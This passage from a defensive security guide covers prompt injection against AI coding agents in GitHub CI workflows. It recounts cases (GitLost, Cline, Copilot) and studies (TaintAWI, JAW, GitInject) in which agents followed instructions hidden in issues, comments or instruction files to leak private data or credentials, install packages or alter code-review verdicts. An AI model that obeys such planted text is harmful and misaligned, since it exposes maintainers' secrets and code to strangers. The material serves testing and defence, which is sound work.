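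A maintainer can apply the Rule of Two without tracking anything, since most of the answers are in the workflow file and the job's inventory. But it is much coarser than the intersection rule. An agent that reads strangers' issues and can close any issue, but holds no secrets, passes the Rule of Two if the maintainer doesn't count the issue tracker as a sensitive system. The intersection rule would prevent that agent from closing one stranger's issue at another's request.

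Meta offers the rule as a design framework and reports no benchmark results for it. It warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it. One of its examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. To stay within the rule's limit of two properties, the agent reads only material that has been filtered by author. A maintainer makes the same choice by setting a high minimum level in GitHub's integrity filter.

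### How close CI products come

No CI product appears to enforce the full intersection rule. GitHub Agentic Workflows comes closest. GitHub Next compares the approach of its integrity filter to FIDES and says the filter is built on a formal model of information flow. In that model, an agent can write only to places that require no more integrity than the agent has.

The filter usually keeps untrusted text from the agent, so the agent's integrity doesn't need to fall. Code documentation on pkg.go.dev describes another mode, "propagate", in which the agent may read the text but loses any integrity tags the text lacks. Writes that would break the rules stay blocked. This mode is close to the intersection rule, but GitHub's guide to integrity filtering covers only removing items. The tags also represent broad levels such as `approved`, so they couldn't distinguish a stranger's right to close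 their own issue from a right to close any issue.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that followed FIDES. GitHub's tool server can now label its results, and Copilot's command-line program has an experimental setting that checks the labels before calls to some tools, but not yet all. The server labels everything from a public repository untrusted and everything from a private one trusted. The labels therefore wouldn't distinguish the maintainer's issue from a stranger's in the example repository, and they would mark a customer's text as trusted if someone pasted it into an issue in a private repository.

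### Applying the rule to GitLost, Cline and Copilot

The intersection rule would have stopped GitLost when the agent tried to open the private file. The outsider who wrote the issue couldn't read that repository, so the agent would have lost access to it after reading the issue. In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi calls the agent a "credentialed actor" with read access that the attacker doesn't have, and the rule removes that extra access.

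This depends on the agent reading the issue first. If the workflow had loaded the private file before the agent saw the issue, the rule wouldn't have stopped the leak, because any stranger may post a comment. Preventing this also requires confidentiality labels. Microsoft's prototype would stop an agent from posting in public once it had read both untrusted text and private data, in either order.

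GitHub's gateway has a related control that can restrict its output channel to data from listed repositories. However, its documentation pairs access to `"all"` repositories with an output setting that accepts everything. In that configuration, the control would not protect an agent with GitLost's broad access.

In the attack on Cline that Khan described, the rule would have stopped the agent from installing the stranger's package, because a stranger has no right to run programs in a job that holds the project's API key and can write to its shared cache. The rule would have had to cover shell commands as well as calls to GitHub, since a proxy that monitored only GitHub's API wouldn't have detected the package's installation script running or the cache filling up. A general permission to install dependencies would also have let the attack through.

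The rule is harder to apply to the Copilot case. A stranger wrote the issue, so once the agent had read it, the rule would have blocked it from pushing the branch that carried the credentials. But the rule would also have blocked the legitimate fix that the person who assigned the issue wanted. A project using the rule would need a way to approve such an issue. If assigning the issue counted as approval, the agent would have followed the hidden comment with the assigner's permissions, and the attack would have worked. The rule would have stopped the attack only if approval required someone to read the text that GitHub doesn't display.

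### Endorsing text after reading it

The main objection to the rule is that it makes agents useless on public input, and the benchmark results support that objection. Under the rule, an agent that reads strangers' issues can no longer do most of what maintainers install it for. A project might reasonably accept some risk instead, or use agents only in private repositories.

Narrow grants answer the objection for simple, repeated tasks such as labelling. For larger tasks, the maintainer can **endorse** a stranger's text, which means reading it and taking responsibility for it. Under the rule, the text then counts as the maintainer's, so the `summon` agent can read an endorsed crash report without losing the right to push a branch.

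The approval labels and reactions in GitHub's integrity filter are already a form of endorsement. According to GitHub, a reaction counts only if the account adding it is at the `approved` level or higher, unless the maintainer changes that setting. Maintainers can also choose refusal labels, which override an approval label on the same issue.

These signals endorse an issue, not a particular version of its text, and nothing ensures that the maintainer has seen all of it. A more dependable procedure for the example repository would be:

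1. Open the issue's source text instead of the formatted page, using a viewer that shows invisible characters. GitHub's edit box reveals HTML comments but not every invisible character.
2. Look for requests that the reported problem doesn't explain, such as installing a package, changing a workflow or visiting a link.
3. Record a fingerprint (a hash) of the exact text, and have the workflow stop if the text has changed by the time the agent reads it.
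4. Give the agent only the endorsed text. Later comments and linked pages need their own endorsement.

A simpler version needs no new software. The maintainer opens a new issue, describes the bug in their own words, locks the conversation so that strangers can't comment, and calls the agent there. This takes a few minutes longer than writing "@claude please fix this". The agent also has to run without open shell or web access, or it could still fetch the original report.

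Endorsing every new issue doesn't scale, and neither does approving every change. Endorsement works better for `summon`, where the maintainer has already chosen one issue that deserves attention. `triage` doesn't need endorsement because it is only permitted to apply one of four labels, and the maintainer has already accepted the worst that could result.

Even a careful maintainer can endorse a harmful request. A stranger might report a real bug and recommend a fix that introduces a vulnerability, without hiding anything or writing anything that looks like an instruction to a model. The same report could mislead the maintainer even if no agent were involved, so the proposed code still needs the same review as any outside contribution.

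## Testing a workflow and responding to a breach

Settings that look right in a workflow file can still fail on a live runner, so a maintainer should test the whole setup before strangers do. The audit goes in this order:

1. Trace every piece of text a stranger can write to the prompts it reaches, then trace the agent's answer to any script or workflow that uses it.
2. Copy the repository, put dummy credentials in the copy, and post harmless test instructions at each entry point found in the trace.
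3. Check what changed on GitHub and on the runner. The agent's reply is poor evidence, because a model can describe its own actions wrongly.
4. Attempt each forbidden action directly, without relying on a stranger's text to cause it, and see whether the job's limits stop it.

The maintainer should repeat the tests after any change to the model, the action's version, or the job's tools and permissions, because the change can invalidate earlier results.

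### Tracing text through workflow files

In the example repository, the maintainer can do the trace by reading one file. An organisation with hundreds of workflows needs a static analyser, which examines files without running them. TaintAWI, which Wang and colleagues published in May 2026, works as follows:

1. It looks up each AI action in a catalogue that records which inputs become prompts, which outputs contain the model's answer, and which settings restrict callers.
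2. It turns the workflow into a graph that links event fields, environment variables, scripts and the outputs of steps and jobs.
3. It marks every field that an outsider can write as tainted and follows the links from there.
4. When tainted text enters a prompt, it treats the model's answer as tainted too and follows the answer into later scripts.
5. It discards any path that an effective guard blocks, such as a write-access check. An asterisk in the caller setting doesn't count as a guard, and neither does a prompt that tells the model to ignore injections.

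Without the fourth step, TaintAWI covered only 103 of the 496 confirmed cases. The researchers also ran four other scanners, whose analysis stopped at the prompt. The best covered 78 of the confirmed cases and raised 2,079 alerts. The comparison is biased towards TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own reports.

TaintAWI took about 12 minutes to analyse the 13,392 workflows and reported 519 of them. The researchers reviewed each report by hand and judged 496 exploitable. Of these, 153 were already public but unfixed, and 343 were previously unknown. Guards had blocked the path in another 362 workflows. In 335 of those, the guard was the action's own caller check, which few AI actions offer. Only 56 had an effective check written by the workflow's author.

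The researchers prioritized 187 of the unknown cases, in repositories that had stars or had run workflows successfully. For 102 of these, they found no private way to report a vulnerability, so they asked the maintainers to provide one before sending details. They formally reported the other 85 and had received 26 responses when they wrote the paper. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of those cases and acknowledged the other two, one of which was OpenAI's issue labeller. A project can provide a private channel by turning on GitHub's private vulnerability reporting, but someone needs to read the reports.

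In the example repository, TaintAWI should report the original `triage` job but probably not `summon`. The write-access check on `summon` counts as an effective guard, even though a stranger's crash report can still reach that agent.

### What a clean scan can miss

The paper gives TaintAWI's precision as 95.6%, which is the share of its reports that were correct. The share of vulnerable workflows that it found is a different quantity, called recall:

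$$\text{precision}=\frac{496}{496+23}\approx 95.6\%\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{496}{496+\text{missed cases}}$$

Nobody knows how many vulnerable workflows TaintAWI missed. If it had missed 500, it would have found only about half of the vulnerable workflows in the sample, but its precision would still be 95.6%.

To look for misses, the researchers examined 400 alerts that other scanners had raised and TaintAWI hadn't. Thirteen were real vulnerabilities, which TaintAWI had missed because its catalogue was incomplete or because it couldn't follow some of the scripts. This check couldn't find vulnerabilities that every scanner missed, so it doesn't provide a recall figure either.

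The researchers recommend putting only the issue number in the prompt and letting the agent fetch the text with a restricted command, as the rewritten `triage` workflow does. TaintAWI would probably find no path in such a workflow because an issue number isn't tainted, but the agent still reads whatever the stranger wrote. The maintainer therefore has to add everything the agent's tools can fetch to the trace by hand.

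TaintAWI also leaves out script injection without a model, poisoned caches and flaws in the actions themselves. Attackers use these older routes against the same repositories. While hackerbot-claw was attacking projects, Openwall (2026) warned that the attacker was looking for privileged workflows that ran code from forks, put unchecked input into shell scripts or didn't check who had started them. In the akri project, a malicious pull request added a shell command to a script. The attack that worked at Datadog was also script injection. A scan for agent flaws alone would have missed both, so the audit also needs a general workflow scanner, such as GitHub's CodeQL with its rules for Actions.

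### Tracing text during a run

Running the workflow shows which text reaches the model. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called JAW that traces this text and then attacks the workflow automatically. The study is separate from Guan's disclosure of the same title, though Guan is also an author of the paper.

JAW first works out what an outsider's issue or comment must contain to start the agent. It puts marker strings in the fields the outsider controls and records the final request to the model to see which markers arrived and any warnings around them. It also tests the agent's tools to learn their limits. Finally, a model writes attack text to fit those conditions and revises it after each failure.

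With this method, the researchers found 4,174 GitHub workflows and eight templates for n8n, another automation platform, that an attacker could hijack. The findings involved 15 widely used GitHub actions, including the official ones for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen CLI and Cursor CLI. The total is much higher than TaintAWI's 496, but the two studies counted different things. JAW includes attacks in which an authorised person starts the run and a stranger either hid an instruction beforehand or changes the text afterwards, while TaintAWI discards a path when only trusted people can start the agent. The example's `summon` job is a target under JAW's definition.

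A maintainer can use harmless marker words, without any attack text, to test what reaches the agent. They can put a different nonsense word in an issue's title, its visible text, an HTML comment, a later comment and an edited comment. For pull requests, they can add words to the branch name, a file name, a code comment and an instruction file. They then start the agent and search its log for each word. A full log of model requests is best, because an ordinary run log may leave out part of what the model received. If a word that should have been filtered out appears in a request, the filtering has a gap.

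### Setting up the copy

The agent needs a working model API key, so the maintainer should create one for the test with a low spending limit. Every other secret can keep its real name but contain a random string. The workflow token in the copy of the repository is real, but it works only on that copy. The maintainer should also disable release workflows in case a test triggers them.

A private copy keeps test instructions out of public view but changes some of the conditions. An outside account can't open an issue there without an invitation, and GitHub may label an invited account a `COLLABORATOR`, which would get its text past an author filter. GitHub's integrity filter also has no default minimum on private repositories. To test caller checks, author filters and pull requests from forks, the maintainer needs a short-lived public repository and a second account with no rights in it.

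These tests suit the example:

| Harmless instruction | Where to put it | What to check | Acceptable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a different issue | A new issue | Labels on every issue | Only the new issue has changed |
| Create an empty file | A new issue | Branches, tags and commits | `triage` has created nothing |
| Repeat a dummy secret | A new issue, and a crash report used with `summon` | Comments, logs and branches, including encoded text | The agent's job had no access to the secret |
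| Request a page from the maintainer's test server | The same places | The server's access log | No request arrived |
| Ignore a bug planted in the code | An instruction file in a fork's pull request | The agent's review, with and without the file | Both reviews mention the bug |

The last test needs two runs, one with the instruction file and one without it. If the agent doesn't report the bug when the file is present, the maintainer needs the other run to tell whether the agent obeyed the file or would have missed the bug anyway.

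### What live testing found

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of test. The framework creates a public repository, installs a real agent workflow, posts the attack and waits for the run to finish. It then queries GitHub's API to find what changed and deletes the repository. For attacks on the agent's judgement, a model grades the review, and the researchers checked every grade themselves.

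Researchers tested workflows for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline with eleven attacks. Some attacks stole credentials or private information, some changed the agent's verdict on code, and one increased the owner's bill. Of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded against at least one model, including five of ten attempts to steal credentials and five of six to change a verdict. The billing attack succeeded against all four agents. It cost the owner about $1.11 per pull request when the agent complied and $0.32 when it refused, so the attack can waste money even when a model resists every instruction.

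An instruction's location mattered more than its wording. Excluding the attack on the bill, six of the nine models in the main comparison refused every attack in the body of an issue or pull request. Seven followed at least one instruction placed in `CLAUDE.md`, `AGENTS.md` or `GEMINI.md` on the pull request's branch. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both instruction-file attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both. Newer competing models are now available, and Anthropic's action now restores several instruction files from the base branch. Maintainers should therefore test the current version instead of relying on these results.

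The researchers also tested defences against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They used five ordinary review tasks to measure how each defence affected normal reviews.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| `persist-credentials: false` on the checkout | 6 | 5 |
| Restricted tools | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
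| The three defences above together | 2 | 4 |
| Only trusted authors can trigger a review | 0 | 4 |
| All of the above | 0 | 3 |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

The checkout setting is the obvious place to start because it stopped three attacks and had no drawbacks. The author restriction stopped all nine attacks in the set, partly because they all came from outsiders. Preventing the agent from merging protects the code, but its review can still be wrong or disclose a secret.

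### Why simulated tests and insider accounts mislead

Many prompt injection benchmarks use imitation tools, which are cheaper than live runs but don't reproduce what is on a runner. Isbarov and colleagues compared three benchmarks with live results for 69 attack paths, of which 14 worked. AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES, wrongly predicted that ten of those 14 would fail. A simulator can even miss every working attack and still look accurate overall. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted that all 14 would fail, but they agreed with the live results 79.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo, because most of the paths did fail.

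A live test from the wrong account can be just as misleading. A model generated an attack that hid instructions in the output of a failing test, which an agent would read when it tried to repair the build. The attack worked all five times from the repository owner's account and moved a release tag to unreviewed code. The workflow's agent job never ran when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because the job depended on a field that GitHub leaves empty for pull requests from forks. The researchers dropped the attack from their results. A maintainer who had tested only as the owner would have recorded a serious flaw that outsiders couldn't exploit.

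### What counts as a pass

A job passes when something other than the model's judgement prevents the forbidden action. If the agent merely declines, the test is inconclusive.

To test whether the workflow's limits would stop a stranger's request even if the model complied, the maintainer can move the request from the issue to the agent's prompt in a test copy of the repository, so that it looks like a legitimate task. If the rewritten `triage` agent tries to close another issue and no tool or permission allows it, that limit will also hold when a stranger makes the same request. If the model still declines, a short script can attempt the action with the agent's token and network access.

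The apply step needs its own tests. The maintainer can give it handwritten proposals that contain an unknown label, a second comment or another issue's number, and confirm that it rejects each one or ignores the extra value. A job that passes all of these tests may still produce wrong labels and poor replies, but the maintainer has already accepted that risk.

A few refusals prove as little in a test as they did at Datadog. Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times and used a standard 95% interval to estimate the true success rate. When all $n$ attempts fail, the interval's upper end is:

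$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2},\qquad z\approx 1.96$$

If an attack fails in all five trials, the upper limit of the 95% Wilson interval for its success rate is still 43.4%. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 380 refusals in a row, and the result would apply only to that wording, model and configuration. A log from the real repository that shows no attacks doesn't establish that the workflow is safe either, since hidden attacks are rare across GitHub and the project may not have faced one yet.

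For some tasks, restricting an agent's permissions can't prevent failure, so there is no restriction to test. An agent reviewing code can miss a bug whatever its permissions are. Maintainers should therefore treat an AI review of a stranger's code as advice, and never as the approval that allows a merge.

### Signs of misuse

Recent campaigns that used stolen GitHub tokens show what to look for after a breach. An attacker who stole a long-lived token by tricking an agent could use it in the same way, though these campaigns didn't depend on tricking one.

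In the Gheist campaign, which Wiz tracked from September 2026, attackers planted workflows in more than 13,500 branches. Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026) explains that the workflows encoded each secret to evade GitHub's masking, then printed it in the run log. The attackers downloaded the log through GitHub's API and deleted the run.

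A campaign called wfx-loot followed in November. According to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026), the attackers reversed their changes within a minute and deleted the workflow runs, often leaving only a gap in the run numbers. They had first opened a harmless pull request to check that a stolen token could write to the repository. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* quotes StepSecurity's warning that anyone who finds such a pull request should treat the account that opened it as compromised.

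| Where to look | Signs of misuse |
|---|---|
| Run history and logs | Missing run numbers, runs on unknown branches, blocks of encoded text |
| Issues and comments | Credentials or encoded text in a bot's comment, bot edits to other people's issues |
| Branches and pull requests | Workflow changes that someone quickly reversed, identical pull requests across several repositories |
| Caches | New entries under names that a release workflow restores, release runs with missing dependencies |
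| GitHub's audit log | Unfamiliar client programs, one token used across many repositories within minutes |
| Cloud and model accounts | Logins from a workflow on an unknown branch, new access keys, unexplained spending |

Several of these signs have innocent explanations. A colleague may have deleted a run, and GitHub removes old cache entries automatically. The maintainer should compare when they occurred, since a strange issue followed by a bot comment and then a new cache entry is more worrying than any one of them alone.

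GitHub may also stop a malicious run before it does anything. Since 28 July 2026 it has held suspicious runs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that every public Gheist run Wiz examined was still on hold. The protection doesn't cover private repositories, where Gheist workflows did run. It also failed to stop about 1,970 public wfx-loot runs in November. If GitHub holds a run, someone should read the workflow file on that branch before approving it.

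### The order of response

1. Stop the workflow. Disable it in GitHub's settings and cancel its current runs, which also ends the life of their workflow tokens. If the attacker could push code, disable Actions for the whole repository, because another branch may contain a malicious workflow. Save the logs, event records and edit histories at once, before anyone deletes them.
2. Revoke every credential the job could reach. The inventory provides the list, to which the responder should add any token that pushed a suspicious commit. Revoke each credential at the service that issued it, because deleting a secret from GitHub leaves the credential valid.
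3. Confirm each revocation by making a harmless request with the old credential and checking that the service rejects it. Cline skipped this check after deleting the wrong npm token, and someone used the leaked one eight days later.
4. Remove any access the attacker created. In the wfx-loot campaign, changed trust rules on Amazon's cloud and new login credentials on Microsoft's survived the replacement of every secret.
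5. Clear the caches and discard saved build files. Rebuild any runner that the project operates itself, since a program left there could capture the new credentials.
6. Check every branch, tag and release since the earliest suspicious event. Compare published packages with code that someone has reviewed, and withdraw any that differ without a good reason.
7. Fix the route the attacker used, repeat the audit, and only then install new credentials and restart the workflow.

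Revoking credentials comes before cleaning the repository because a stolen credential works from anywhere, even after the repository is clean. Issuing new credentials comes last because any remaining malicious code could steal them too. Incomplete cleaning is apparently common. Help Net Security reports that in more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot attackers inserted their code into workflow files left behind by an earlier campaign.

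The search may need to cover more than one repository. About one in six of the wfx-loot probes went to a repository that the compromised account didn't own but could write to. A personal token stolen from the example's maintainer would also endanger every other project they help maintain.

Releases need checking even if nobody has compromised the publishing account. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* describes how attackers in the Megalodon campaign put malicious code in the repository of Tiledesk, a software project. The maintainer then unknowingly published seven infected versions from his own npm account, so the account's history would have looked normal.

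If the example's original `triage` job were breached, the maintainer would have only one lasting credential to revoke, the model API key, because the workflow token expires when the job ends. Checking the code would take longer, because an attacker could have used that token to change any unprotected branch while it was valid. After the rewrite, if the apply step's limits held, the maintainer would mainly have to review the labels and comments that step had added.
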